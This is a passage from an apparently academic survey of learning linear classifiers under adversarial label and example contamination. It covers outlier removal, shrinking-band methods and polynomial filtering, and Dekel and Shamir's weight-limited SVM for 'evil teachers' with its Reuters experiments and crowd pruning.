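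A simple alternative is to average the examples. Suppose the honest examples are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the true boundary passes through its centre. The learner reverses the direction of every "no" example, averages all the examples, and places its boundary at right angles to the average. By symmetry, the average of the honest examples points in the correct direction. But it is short, because in high dimensions most of the sphere lies close to any given boundary through the centre. With n = 100 dimensions, an honest example contributes only about 0.08 on average in the correct direction.

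An adversary can place all its examples at a single point to the side, where each contributes a sideways pull of 1. At η = 1%, the total sideways pull is 0.01 and the correct pull is 0.079, so the boundary tilts by about 7 degrees and the error is 4%. At η = 5%, the tilt is 33 degrees and the error is 18.5%.

Coordination of this kind can be detected in the data. The average squared distance of honest points from the centre, measured along any one direction, is 1/n, or 0.01 here. If 5% of the examples are at a single point, the average over all examples rises to about 0.06 in the direction of that point. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) gives an algorithm that looks for such increases. It uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is suspiciously large, the algorithm removes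 every example that lies far out along it, then repeats the search. When it finds no more directions with suspiciously large variance, it averages the remaining examples.

The algorithm also removes some honest examples, but few. With m examples, each round removes at least 4m·ln(m)/n poisoned examples and at most 6n·ln(m) honest ones. If m = n³, each round removes at least 2n/3 poisoned examples for every honest one.

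The variance is now at most of order ln(m)/n in every direction, so a share η of surviving poisoned examples can shift the average by at most about √(η·ln(m)/n). The clean examples move the average in the correct direction by an amount of order 1/√n, so the poisoned ones tilt the boundary by an angle of at most order √(η·ln m). Since m is a power of n/ε, the learner can tolerate a poisoning rate of order ε²/log(n/ε) for an error of ε.

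### Refitting in a shrinking band

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, raised the tolerated rate to order ε, with no dependence on n. Their algorithm minimises the hinge loss instead of averaging. The hinge loss is a common substitute for the number of disagreements because it is much easier to minimise. It is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of at least τ. Closer to the boundary, the loss rises steadily to 1 at the boundary, and it keeps rising with distance on the wrong side. A false example at a distance of 100τ on the wrong side has a loss of 101, as much as 101 examples on the boundary. The hinge loss is therefore as vulnerable to far-out points as the average is.

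The algorithm starts from a rough boundary and improves it in about log(1/ε) rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw new examples and keep only those within a narrow band around the current boundary.
2. Give each example a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weighted variance is small in every direction close to the one at right angles to the boundary, while most of the total weight remains.
3. Find a new boundary, close to the current one, that minimises the weighted hinge loss, with τ proportional to the width of the band.
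4. Make the band narrower by a constant factor.

The algorithm can ignore examples outside the band because the boundaries still under consideration are all close together and give nearly the same answers there. Inside the band, a moderate error rate is acceptable. If the band contains 10% of honest cases and the new boundary is wrong on a tenth of the cases in the band, this adds only 1 percentage point to the overall error.

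The band also makes poison easier to detect. All the points in it lie close to the current boundary, so their variance is tiny perpendicular to that boundary and in nearby directions. Klivans and colleagues had to allow for the variance of ordinary data in every direction, but here a much stricter limit on variance applies in the only directions that matter. Each example also gets a weight instead of being kept or discarded, so a doubtful example can count a little.

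The adversary's best response is to put all its examples in the band. If the band contains 10% of honest cases and η = 1%, then about 9% of the examples in the band are poisoned. By the last round the band's width is of order ε, and the poisoned share there is of order η/ε. The algorithm works as long as this share stays below some constant, so it tolerates η of order ε. Because it needs labels only for examples in the band, the number of labels grows as a power of log(1/ε), compared with at least 1/ε for learners that label every example they draw.

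### Comparing the tolerated rates

The table evaluates the formulas for the uniform distribution at ε = 0.1 and n = 100. The formulas omit constant factors, so the percentages show how the rates scale but are not reliable estimates of the rates themselves.

| Method | Tolerated rate | At ε = 0.1, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a learner on many batches | (ε/n)·ln(n/ε) | 0.69% |
| Averaging | ε/√n | 1% |
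| Averaging after removing points that are too close together | ε/(n·ln(n/ε))^(1/4) | 2% |
| Averaging after removing outliers | ε²/ln(n/ε) | 0.14% |
| Refitting in a shrinking band | ε | 10% |

Adam Kalai and colleagues had earlier obtained the rates for plain averaging and for the removal of close pairs. Removing close pairs works because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are usually far apart. By these formulas, outlier removal is worse than either method at n = 100, but its rate depends on n only through a logarithm, so it overtakes plain averaging at about 14,000 dimensions and the removal of close pairs at about 90 million. In 100 dimensions with a million examples, the published outlier-removal algorithm would never remove a point, because its threshold for suspicious variance is higher than any set of points on the sphere can reach. Its proof assumes that n is large.

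The 10% figure for the shrinking band needs a similar caution. Awasthi and colleagues proved that their algorithm works if η is below Cε for some unspecified positive constant C. They established that the tolerated rate doesn't fall as the number of attributes grows and is within a constant factor of the best possible.

The methods also differ in what they assume about the clean data. Rerunning a learner works for any distribution, while averaging relies on the symmetry of the sphere. Klivans and colleagues extended outlier removal to isotropic log-concave distributions, which are centred at zero, have equal variance in every direction, and have a density whose logarithm is concave. These include the Gaussian and, after rescaling, the uniform distribution on any convex shape. Averaging gives only a weak hypothesis on such data, so their algorithm must combine many, and the tolerated rate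 drops to order ε³/log²(n/ε), or 0.002% in the example. Awasthi and colleagues assume the same kind of distribution but still tolerate a rate of order ε. Both results require the true boundary to pass through the centre of the data, though later work removed this restriction for the shrinking band.

### Yes-or-no attributes

Many real datasets are not log-concave. If each attribute records whether a word occurs in a message, each case is a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and a narrow band around a boundary may contain a large share of the cases. For example, if a rule adds two attributes, each coded as +1 or −1, the total is zero in half of all cases. Those cases lie on the boundary, so any band around it, however narrow, contains at least half of the data.

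*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm for this setting whose running time is polynomial in both n and 1/ε. The algorithm assumes that all corners of the cube are equally likely. It first identifies the few attributes with the most influence on the label. The combined effect of the many remaining attributes roughly follows a bell curve, so the algorithm can treat it as random noise while it estimates the large weights. It then estimates the small weights by minimising a hinge loss. It also tries rules that use only the influential attributes, in case the others don't matter.

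Chandrasekaran and colleagues have shown that discrete data don't rule out polynomial running time, but their guarantee is still far from practical. The error is at most of order η^(1/c) + ε for a constant c, and the proof for corrupted labels gives c = 25. For η^(1/25) to fall to 10%, η would have to be 10^−25. They note that it may be possible to improve the constant.

### Filtering with polynomials

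Another approach takes longer to run but achieves errors close to the floors. Many rules can be approximated by a low-degree polynomial in the attributes that is near +1 for most "yes" cases and near −1 for most "no" cases. If the adversary changes only labels, the learner can fit the polynomial with the smallest total absolute error and answer according to its sign. An adversary who replaces whole examples can defeat this method with a single point far from the centre of the data, where a polynomial can take enormous values.

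Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, solved this by filtering the training set first. The learner needs a reference sample of clean cases, which can be unlabelled. Among the low-degree polynomials whose absolute value averages close to zero over the reference sample, the filter finds the one with the highest average over the training set. If that average is small, the filter stops. Otherwise it removes the training points where the polynomial is largest. It sets the cut-off so that such points are at least R times as common in the training set as in the reference sample. Apart from a small margin, at most one in every R removed points is therefore honest.

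The filter works even though the learner doesn't know the polynomial p that approximates the true rule. On clean examples p is close to +1 or −1, so p² − 1, which is also a low-degree polynomial, is close to zero. After filtering, the average of p² − 1 over the training set must also be small, so few remaining points can give p a large value. The learner can then fit a polynomial as if the adversary had changed only labels. Its error under nasty noise is at most 2η + ε, which matches the lower bound for deterministic hypotheses.

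This settled a long-standing question, as many researchers had believed that low-degree polynomials helped only against false labels. The result applies to far more than single halfspaces. For regions bounded by k flat surfaces, with ε fixed at 0.1, the running time is about n^(log k), the same as the best known for label noise alone. Low-degree polynomials must rarely take values far above their average on the clean distribution, which is true for Gaussian and other log-concave data and for independent yes-or-no attributes.

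Klivans and colleagues also considered training sets in which the adversary supplies more than half of the examples but removes none. Let Q be the size of the whole training set divided by the number of clean examples. The error is at most Q times the share of the whole training set that the best rule contradicts, plus ε. If the adversary supplies half the examples and the best rule contradicts 3% of the whole set, the error is at most 6% + ε. The guarantee is useful when most of the added examples happen to be correct, as in a large collection of uncertain quality, but uninformative when they are all false. It also requires a stronger kind of approximation, with one polynomial always above the rule and another always below, which makes the running time much longer for some classes.

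In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (September 2026), Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues reduced the error from 2η + ε to η + ε, the lowest possible for randomized hypotheses when the learner knows the distribution. They also showed that a learner can reach this error with a polynomial number of ERM runs, which answered the question Blanc had left open.

Their algorithm works in rounds. In each round it assigns weights to the candidate rules and takes their weighted majority vote as its hypothesis. For each candidate, it then calculates the hypothesis's error against that candidate, minus the amount of tampering that must have occurred if that candidate is the true rule. Blanc had proved that the weighted average of this excess is always small. The algorithm shifts weight towards candidates with a large excess, using a standard method which ensures that, over many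 rounds, the weighted average excess is nearly as large as that of any single candidate. Every candidate's excess, averaged over the rounds, must therefore be small, including the true rule's. The final hypothesis picks a round at random and gives the answer of that round's hypothesis.

For halfspaces, a learner can fit polynomials instead of using ERM, which takes about n^(1/ε²) steps. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 100^100, or 10^200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The running time is polynomial in n for any fixed ε, but it grows rapidly as ε shrinks. The shrinking-band method stays fast when ε is small, but its error is a larger, unspecified multiple of η. All of these learners rely on some knowledge of the clean distribution. There is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn halfspaces to near the error floor under every distribution when the label noise is adversarial.

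### Is nasty noise harder than malicious noise for fast learners?

An adversary who can choose which examples to replace raises the lowest achievable error by at most a small factor. The effect on computing time could be much larger. Blanc and colleagues found that this effect depends on whether the learner has to work for every distribution of cases.

If a learner must work for every distribution, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise. Suppose an efficient learner has an error of at most e under malicious noise at rate η, for every distribution. Blanc and colleagues showed how to convert it into an efficient learner whose error under nasty noise at the same rate is at most e(1 − η) + η, apart from a factor of 1.01. At η = 10%, the error floor for malicious noise, 11.1%, becomes 20%, which is the floor for nasty noise with deterministic hypotheses.

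The proof splits a replacement into a removal and an addition. The learner can already cope with added examples. Removing honest examples has the same effect as drawing them from a slightly different distribution, and the learner works for that distribution too. At worst, the learner is wrong on everything the adversary removed, which accounts for the extra η. The nasty adversary also sees the whole training set before acting, but an earlier result by Blanc and Gregory Valiant shows that this gives it little extra power if the learner uses more examples. Consequently, Kearns and Li's method of rerunning a learner on many batches has a counterpart for nasty noise.

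A learner designed for one known distribution may depend on examples that the adversary can remove. Blanc and colleagues proved that in this setting, if one-way functions exist, then for any number r there is a class that an efficient learner can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn even to 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

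In one class of functions, some examples reveal the bits of an encoded secret key, and the labels of the others come from a function that looks random to anyone without the key. An adversary limited to malicious noise can't choose which honest examples disappear, so to attack a bit, it adds an example that contradicts the honest one. The learner sees the contradiction and treats the bit as missing. Even when many bits are missing, the encoding lets the learner narrow the key down to a short list of candidates, which it can test on the other examples.

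The nasty adversary replaces the honest example, so it can change the bit without leaving a contradiction. The encoded keys consist mostly of zeros, so the adversary can make every key look the same by changing the few ones to zeros. A learner with unlimited time could still try all the keys, so the gap exists only for efficient learners.

This learner treats a contradiction as evidence of tampering. Many others ignore contradictions, in that their output stays the same if the training set gains two copies of a case, one labelled yes and one labelled no. Plain averaging of points is an example, since the two copies cancel out. Blanc and colleagues proved that an efficient learner of this second kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate η yields one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, even for a fixed distribution. The rate halves because an adversary limited to malicious noise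 needs two added examples to match one replacement by the nasty adversary: the opposite of an honest example, which cancels it, and a false example of its own. If one-way functions exist, no general conversion can improve on this factor of two.

The class with the hidden key is artificial, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether paying attention to contradictions helps a learner with any natural class.

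## Dekel and Shamir's algorithm for good and evil teachers

Unlike the learners described so far, Dekel and Shamir's learner is told which teacher supplied each label. Labels from a teacher who often lies fit badly with everyone else's, so the learner can limit that teacher's influence.

The training set starts as m unlabelled cases, drawn at random from the same distribution as the test cases. A random split divides them among k teachers, and each teacher t labels only his own share, S_t. A good teacher picks each case's label with the same probabilities as in the test distribution, so two good teachers might disagree about a hard case. The evil teachers don't know which cases the good ones received, and together they label a fraction η of the cases, where η must be less than half. Real teachers vary in skill and effort, and Dekel and Shamir call the division into two types a harsh simplification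 that makes a rigorous theory possible.

Only one teacher labels each case. Having three teachers label each case would help to expose bad ones, but the same number of labels would then cover only a third as many cases.

In principle, the learner might not need to know who supplied each label. Because the split is random, evil teachers can't choose which cases they label, only whether to lie about them. Sloan's proof, which Diochnos presents, deals with almost the same situation. If some linear rule is always right on clean data and the evil teachers label fewer than half of the cases, ERM will find a good rule given enough examples. But ERM is NP-hard for linear rules, and a few badly wrong examples can mislead the practical methods that minimise the hinge loss instead. Knowing who supplied each label helps make up for this weakness.

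### Support vector machines and dual weights

The algorithm is a modified support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for learning linear classifiers. A 1965 forerunner of the SVM chose the flat boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side, but it worked only if a flat boundary could separate the "yes" examples from the "no" examples perfectly. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to data that no flat boundary can separate by minimising the total amount by which examples fall short of a required margin.

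Like other linear classifiers, an SVM gives each case x a score, written ⟨x, w⟩, where w lists the numbers that multiply the attributes. It answers yes if the score is positive. If we write the label y as +1 for yes and −1 for no, then y⟨x, w⟩ is the example's margin. A positive margin means that the SVM agrees with the label, and a large one means that the case is far from the boundary. The SVM chooses w to minimise

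(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/m) Σ max(0, 1 − y_i⟨x_i, w⟩).

The second term is the average hinge loss with a required margin of 1, so an example with a margin of −3 has a loss of 4. The first term keeps the numbers in w small, since otherwise the SVM could often enlarge the margins by multiplying w by a constant. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms.

There is an equivalent problem, called the dual, in which the unknowns are one weight α_i for each training example. The SVM chooses these weights, each between 0 and 1/m, to maximise

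Σ α_i − (1/(2λ)) Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j ⟨x_i, x_j⟩.

The solution of the dual also gives the solution of the original problem, because w = (1/λ) Σ α_i y_i x_i. The boundary is therefore a weighted combination of the training examples, and α_i measures how strongly example i pulls it. An example with a margin above 1 has a weight of zero, and one with a margin below 1 has the maximum weight, 1/m. Only examples with a margin of exactly 1 can have a weight in between. (In scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, the documentation of a widely used software library, the maximum is an adjustable constant C instead of 1/m.)

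The examples with a positive weight are the support vectors, and removing all the others would not move the boundary. Cortes and Vapnik found that in some real problems as few as 3% of the training examples were support vectors.

If an SVM has found a good boundary and most honest examples have margins well above 1, a good teacher's average dual weight is low, perhaps 20% of the maximum. If an evil teacher flips every label, an example that should have a margin of 3 has a margin of −3 and gets the maximum weight. The SVM therefore gives the most influence to labels that are badly wrong. If 10% of the examples have flipped labels and the maximum weight, while the other 90% average 20% of the maximum, the flipped examples account for 36% of the total weight.

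### Limiting each teacher's average weight

If all teachers were good, the random split would give them similar mixtures of easy and hard cases, and their average weights would be about equal. Dekel and Shamir therefore add a constraint to the dual problem for each teacher t:

(1/|S_t|) Σ_{i in S_t} α_i ≤ (1/m) Σ α_i + s/(m√|S_t|).

The left side is the teacher's average weight, and the first term on the right is the average over the whole training set. The last term is an allowance for chance, with a parameter s that the user sets (Dekel and Shamir call it ε). As a fraction of the maximum weight, the allowance is s/√|S_t|. With s = 3, a teacher with 25 examples may exceed the overall average by up to 60% of the maximum weight, and a teacher with 2,500 examples by up to 6%. The allowance shrinks this way because the average of a random sample typically varies in proportion to one over the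 square root of the sample's size.

The new problem is still convex, so standard optimisation methods can solve it. In terms of w, the constraints turn the fixed required margin of 1 into a different requirement for each teacher:

required margin for teacher t = 1 − mν_t/|S_t| + Σ ν_u,

where the sum runs over all teachers u. Each ν_t is a number that the algorithm chooses along with w. It is zero unless teacher t's average weight has reached the limit. The algorithm minimises the same objective as the SVM, with these required margins in place of 1, plus a charge of sν_t/√|S_t| for each teacher. If every ν_t is zero, the result is an ordinary SVM.

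Suppose 40 teachers have equal shares of the training set, and ν_t is 0.02 for each of ten evil teachers and zero for the other 30. The required margin falls to 0.4 for the evil teachers' examples and rises to 1.2 for the good teachers'. A false label with a margin of −3 then incurs a loss of 3.4 instead of 4. The required margin always averages 1 over the whole training set, so lowering it for suspect teachers raises it for the rest. More of the good teachers' examples then fall short of the required margin and become support vectors, which increases the good teachers' influence.

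The constraint does not exclude any teacher. In the example with 10% flipped labels, a strict limit would reduce the evil teachers' share of the total weight from 36% to about 10%, in proportion to the number of examples they labelled, but their labels would still pull the boundary in the wrong direction.

### How much harm the evil teachers can do

Dekel and Shamir compare their algorithm with an SVM trained on the good teachers' examples alone. No real learner could train this reference SVM, because it would need to know who the good teachers are. Call its solution w⋆, and let R be the greatest length of any case, viewed as a vector. Then w⋆ can't give any case a score larger than B = R‖w⋆‖ in absolute value. The theorems bound how much worse another solution can do than w⋆ on the SVM objective, measured only on the good teachers' examples. (The reference uses a slightly larger λ, to adjust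 for the smaller training set.)

Theorem 1 concerns an ordinary SVM trained on all the examples. Its objective on the good examples exceeds that of w⋆ by at most

(η/(1 − η)) · (1 + B).

The proof uses the fact that the SVM minimises the total loss over all examples, which means its total is no higher than that of w⋆. Even if w⋆ is as wrong as possible about an evil teacher's example, its loss on that example is at most 1 + B. The SVM's total loss on the good examples can therefore exceed that of w⋆ by at most (1 + B) times the number of evil examples. Dividing by the number of good examples gives the bound.

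Theorem 2 concerns the new algorithm. It multiplies the bound in Theorem 1 by the factor

#V/|S_g| + (s·m/|S_g|) · (Σ √|S_t|)/|S_e|,

where |S_g| and |S_e| are the numbers of examples that good and evil teachers labelled, and the sum runs over the evil teachers. If all teachers have n examples each, the second term simplifies to s/((1 − η)√n). The new bound is better than the old one if the whole factor is below 1.

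In the first term, #V is the number of good examples whose margin under w⋆ is at most 1 + (η/(1 − η))(1 + B). The term is small if most good examples have a margin above this threshold. One sentence in Dekel and Shamir's discussion describes the examples counted by #V as those that do reach a high margin, but the definition and the proof require the opposite.

The proof shows why this matters. If the evil teachers' required margin were lowered to −B, even their wrong labels would add no loss for w⋆, so the evil teachers would have no effect on its objective. To keep the average required margin at 1, the good teachers' required margin must rise to 1 + (η/(1 − η))(1 + B). Good examples whose margins already exceed this level still add no loss. Each of the other good examples adds more loss than before, by at most the increase in the required margin, and #V is the number of these examples. The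 second term of the factor comes from the penalties on the ν_t.

Theorem 2 assumes that the required margin stays at 1 or above for every good teacher. Otherwise the algorithm would be discounting honest labels as well. Proposition 1 gives conditions under which ν_t is zero for every good teacher, which is enough to ensure this. The probability is at least

1 − Σ exp(−2|S_t| · (s/√|S_t| − η)²),

where the sum runs over the good teachers, provided that the allowance s/√|S_t| is greater than η for each of them.

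The allowance has to exceed η because evil teachers can lower the overall average. If they choose labels that the SVM fits easily, their examples may have zero weight. The overall average can then be as low as 1 − η times the good teachers' average, and a good teacher could appear to have too much influence. The rest of the allowance covers random variation in the split.

The proof of Proposition 1 relies on the evil teachers not knowing which teacher has which cases. The first step is to solve the problem with constraints on the evil teachers only. The resulting weights do not depend on how the remaining cases are divided among the good teachers, so those cases can then be dealt out at random. Each good teacher's average weight is then the average of a random sample of the good weights, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, gives the exponential terms.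 If every good teacher's average is within the limit, adding the good teachers' constraints does not change the solution. An evil teacher who knew which cases a good teacher had received could choose labels that conflicted specifically with that teacher's, causing the algorithm to discount honest labels.

### The guarantee in numbers

Dekel and Shamir illustrate Proposition 1 with 1,000 examples and 40 teachers, 10 of them evil. Each teacher has 25 examples and s = 3, so the allowance is 60 percentage points. For each of the 30 good teachers, the exponential term is exp(−50 × 0.35²), or about 0.0022. These terms sum to 0.066, so the algorithm leaves all the good teachers alone with probability above 0.93.

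The same allowance makes the constraint on the evil teachers loose. The second term of the factor in Theorem 2 is 3/(0.75 × 5) = 0.8, so the new bound improves on the old one only if fewer than 20% of the good examples lack a high margin. The same threshold follows from the constraint. If the evil teachers' weights average 100% and the good teachers' average 20%, the overall average is 40%, and the limit is 40% plus 60 points, or exactly 100%. The constraint therefore affects a teacher who flips every label only if the good teachers' average is below 20%.

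A different s would not help much. The formula in Proposition 1 gives no guarantee when s is below about 2.55, and the factor is at least 1 when s is 3.75 or more.

More examples per teacher do help. If the same 40 teachers had 2,500 examples each, the probability in Proposition 1 would exceed 0.999 with an allowance of 30 points (s = 15). The second term of the factor would fall to 0.4, and the new bound would be better as long as fewer than 60% of good examples lacked a high margin.

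Dekel and Shamir note that, with a fixed set of teachers, the second term shrinks in proportion to s/√m as the training set grows. This is true if s is fixed, but Proposition 1 requires s to grow with √m, because the allowance must stay above η. For teachers with equal shares, the second term then never falls below η/(1 − η), which is 1/3 when a quarter of the teachers are evil. Proposition 1 gives only a sufficient condition, so Theorem 2 may still apply with a smaller s, but there is no proof of how often it does.

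The bounds also concern the SVM objective, and what they imply about the error rate depends on η. The average hinge loss is at least the share of examples the classifier gets wrong, so a bound on the objective also bounds the error on good examples. With a quarter of the teachers evil, Theorem 2 improves on Theorem 1 only if some good examples have margins above 1 + (1 + B)/3. Since no margin exceeds B, this requires B > 2, and the bound in Theorem 1 is then above 1. Multiplying that bound by at least 0.8 gives a permitted excess of more than 0.8. The theorems therefore can't rule out an error rate of 80% in the paper's example.

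The guarantee is more useful when fewer teachers are evil. Suppose that two of 40 teachers are evil, each teacher has 2,500 examples, and B = 5. Theorem 1 permits an excess of 0.32. Theorem 2 reduces this to about 0.10 if the allowance is 10 points and 20% of good examples lack a high margin. If the reference SVM has an objective of 0.15, the learned classifier's error on good examples is at most 25%, while the ordinary SVM's is guaranteed only to be at most 47%. Standard results extend such bounds from the training set to new cases.

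These bounds are upper limits on the damage, and an ordinary SVM may do much better than its bound. Dekel and Shamir therefore say the comparison should be treated with caution, and they offer it alongside experiments as support for the algorithm's design.

### Tests on Reuters news stories

The experiments used Reuters Corpus Volume 1, a collection of news stories that Reuters had sorted by subject. It contains 806,791 English-language stories from August 1996 to August 1997 (Lewis, Yang and colleagues, *RCV1*, 2004). The stories' topic codes form four broad groups: corporate and industrial news, economics, government and social affairs, and markets. The corporate group contains 374,316 stories.

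Dekel and Shamir gave the learner six problems, one for each pair of groups. In each problem, the learner had to decide which of the two groups a story belonged to, with stories that belonged to both or neither left out. They represented each story as a list of numbers, one per word, with higher numbers for words that were frequent in the story and rare in the collection.

For each problem, they randomly split the stories into equal training and test sets 40 times. They assigned each training story at random to one of 100 teachers. The number of evil teachers, who flipped all their labels, ranged from 5 to 40 in steps of five. The test labels stayed correct. This produced 320 poisoned training sets for each problem, on which they trained both an ordinary SVM and their algorithm with s = 1.

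Dekel and Shamir measured each method's excess error, meaning its test error minus that of an SVM trained on the same stories with every label correct. They divided their algorithm's excess error by that of an SVM trained on the poisoned data. For example, if the test error is 4% with correct labels, 9% for the SVM on poisoned data and 5% for the new algorithm, the ratio is 1/5, or 20%.

The new algorithm was consistently no worse than the SVM, and its advantage grew with the number of evil teachers. On three of the six problems, with the largest numbers of evil teachers, its excess error was 20% of the SVM's. Dekel and Shamir used this ratio to compare problems of unequal difficulty. They did not publish the underlying error rates, so readers can't tell how many percentage points lower the algorithm's error was.

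These tests fall outside the conditions of Proposition 1. A problem with 300,000 stories would give each teacher about 1,500 training examples, and with s = 1 the allowance would be 2.6 percentage points. Proposition 1 requires more than 5 points even with five evil teachers, and more than 40 points with 40 evil teachers. The small allowance probably did no harm because teachers who flip every label stand out. Their high weights raise the overall average above the good teachers' average, so the good teachers stay within the limit. Proposition 1 must also cover evil teachers who keep their weights low, which the experiments did not include.

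The attack was also mild in another way. The evil teachers had a random selection of stories and flipped every label, so anyone who ignored the teachers' names would see the random label noise that Angluin and Laird studied. These training sets differed in that all the false labels came from the same few teachers. Dekel and Shamir acknowledge that a more harmful strategy probably exists, and say they chose the simplest and most obvious one. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) looked for the label flips that would do an SVM the most damage, though their attacker knows the whole training set.

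Because each teacher provides so many labels, the learner could use a simpler defence. It could train a classifier on all the data, count how often each teacher disagrees with it, and remove those who disagree most. A teacher who flips every label would disagree with a reasonably good classifier on almost every story. The 2009 experiments compared the new algorithm only with an ordinary SVM, but Dekel and Shamir developed this kind of pruning in *Vox Populi* for crowds in which each teacher labels only a handful of cases.

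### A second algorithm

Dekel and Shamir also tried applying the limit while the SVM was still learning. They started with stochastic gradient descent, which draws one training example at a time and adjusts w slightly to reduce the objective, taking smaller steps as training goes on. At every stage, w is a weighted sum of the training examples, and an example's weight shows how much it has moved the boundary so far.

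The second algorithm keeps a running average of these weights for each teacher. Before each step, it checks whether the step would put the teacher's average over the limit used in the first algorithm. If so, it shortens the step enough to stay within the limit, or sometimes skips it. A teacher whose examples have already had more than their share of influence therefore has less effect on later updates. *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability* (2022) applies a related idea to neural networks by scaling down the updates from sources whose labels seem noisy.

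The two algorithms have the same limit but performed differently in the Reuters tests. With 10 evil teachers out of 100, the second algorithm's excess error was 60% to 70% of the SVM's. As the number of evil teachers rose, its advantage shrank while the first algorithm's grew. Dekel and Shamir found the difference surprising and had no theoretical analysis of the second algorithm. To choose between the two, an operator would need to know roughly how many teachers were evil.

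### Teachers with different subjects

In practice, people often label what they know about, and some label much more than others. Dekel and Shamir therefore also tested the second algorithm with teachers who were each an expert on one topic. The Reuters stories have 99 topic codes narrower than the four broad groups, and each code had its own teacher, who labelled the stories on that topic. A story with several codes went to one of the matching teachers at random. As before, the evil teachers flipped all their labels.

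The topics vary greatly in size, and Lewis and colleagues counted only five stories for the rarest code in the collection. Five evil teachers therefore sometimes controlled a large part of the training set, while 40 sometimes controlled only a small part. For this reason, Dekel and Shamir plotted the results against the share of false labels instead of the number of evil teachers.

The second algorithm beat the SVM most of the time on five of the six problems. At low to moderate noise, its excess error was often 40% of the SVM's or less. On the sixth problem, telling corporate news from economics, it did slightly worse than the SVM at very low noise and no worse at higher levels. On all six problems, the advantage disappeared once more than 35% of the labels were false.

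One reason this test is harder than the one with randomly assigned stories is that an honest teacher may have an unusually difficult topic. If many stories about company finances read like economic news, the teacher's examples will be close to the boundary and have high weights even when every label is correct. The algorithm can't distinguish such a teacher from a dishonest one by average weight alone. This may explain the poor result for corporate news against economics, though Dekel and Shamir did not investigate the cause.

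Second, the false labels are concentrated in particular topics. Reuters's policy was to give any story with a narrow code the broad code above it too. A teacher whose topic belongs to the corporate group therefore has almost only corporate stories, and if he is evil, he labels nearly all of them as economics. The learner then has to infer that topic's correct label mainly from other topics with a similar vocabulary. In the earlier test, honest labels were in the majority on every topic, apart from chance variation in the small ones.

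### Evil teachers who choose their cases or their names

The search engine that motivated the work doesn't satisfy the assumptions of the theory, because its users choose their own queries. If cases were split randomly among the teachers, evil teachers who labelled a quarter of them would supply only about a quarter of the labels for any common query, however closely they cooperated. But an optimiser can choose an obscure query and supply most of its clicks. The topic experiment approximates this situation.

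An evil teacher can also stay under the limit by lying selectively, because the constraint applies only to his average weight. Suppose the overall average is 20% and the allowance is 2.6 points, as it is for a teacher with 1,500 examples and s = 1. He can give false labels to about 340 cases, each with the maximum weight, if he labels the rest correctly and they are easy enough to have zero weight. The algorithm then treats him like an honest teacher. If the cases were split randomly among teachers, correct labels would still outnumber his lies on any common topic, but when teachers choose their own cases, he could aim all his lies at one target.

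The constraint also depends on each name belonging to a different person. It never restricts a teacher with s² or fewer examples, because the allowance is then at least 100 percentage points, and no teacher's average can exceed the overall average by more than that. With s = 3, an optimiser who wanted to make 900 false clicks could spread them over 100 accounts with nine clicks each, and the constraint would not restrict any of them. The algorithm would then be no better than an ordinary SVM against the tactic that motivated the work. Larger fake accounts are subject to the limit, but each one gets its own allowance.

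Even with real names and a random split, the good teachers must supply most of the labels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues developed a way to pick out the good teachers when most of the others label at random in *What if the Irresponsible Teachers Are Dominating?* (2010). Random labels are easier to handle than those from a coordinated majority of liars. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) explores another option for a learner with a small set of trusted labels. The learner can compare each source with the trusted set and give less weight to those that differ from it.

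## Crowds and data sources that cannot all be trusted

A liar can escape the weight limit in Dekel and Shamir's modified SVM by spreading his labels over many accounts. Their *Vox Populi*, also from 2009, deals with teachers who each label only a few examples. In that paper the number of teachers grows with the number of examples, as it does in a search log, so the learner never has enough labels from one person to judge that person reliably.

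### Pruning teachers who label only a few cases

Their pruning rule trains a classifier on all the labels, then removes every teacher who disagrees with it on more than a fraction T of the cases that teacher labelled. The classifier is used in place of a panel of people who have labelled the same cases.

Suppose an optimiser runs 100 fake accounts that each label nine cases, always falsely, while honest teachers are always right. If cases are assigned to teachers at random and the classifier is right 80% of the time, honest teachers disagree with it on 20% of cases and fake ones on 80%. With T = 25%, a teacher with nine labels is kept if at most two of them conflict with the classifier. An honest teacher has a 74% chance of being kept, and a fake one about three in 10,000. The learner loses about a quarter of its honest teachers, but a search engine with millions of users can spare them.

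Disagreement with the classifier is only a substitute for a teacher's true error rate. If a teacher errs at the same rate r on every case, and the classifier's error is q, they disagree on a share

q + (1 − 2q)r

of cases. This is Angluin and Laird's formula for random label flips, with the classifier's answers in place of the noisy labels. As long as q is below 1/2, worse teachers disagree more, so even a poor classifier ranks them correctly.

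Dekel and Shamir proved that pruning a large crowd never significantly raises the teachers' average rate of disagreement, because teachers with higher rates are less likely to be kept. The benefit depends on how much teachers vary. If their rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average before pruning is 50%. With T = 25%, the formula in *Vox Populi* gives an average after pruning of at most 42% when teachers supply one label each on average, and at most 18% when they supply ten.

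These guarantees assume that cases are assigned to teachers at random and that each teacher's way of labelling is fixed before any data arrive. They also depend on measuring teachers' agreement with a classifier trained partly on the liars' labels. A search-engine optimiser who supplies most of the clicks on an obscure query can train the classifier to agree with him on that query, and pruning may then remove the honest users who contradict him.

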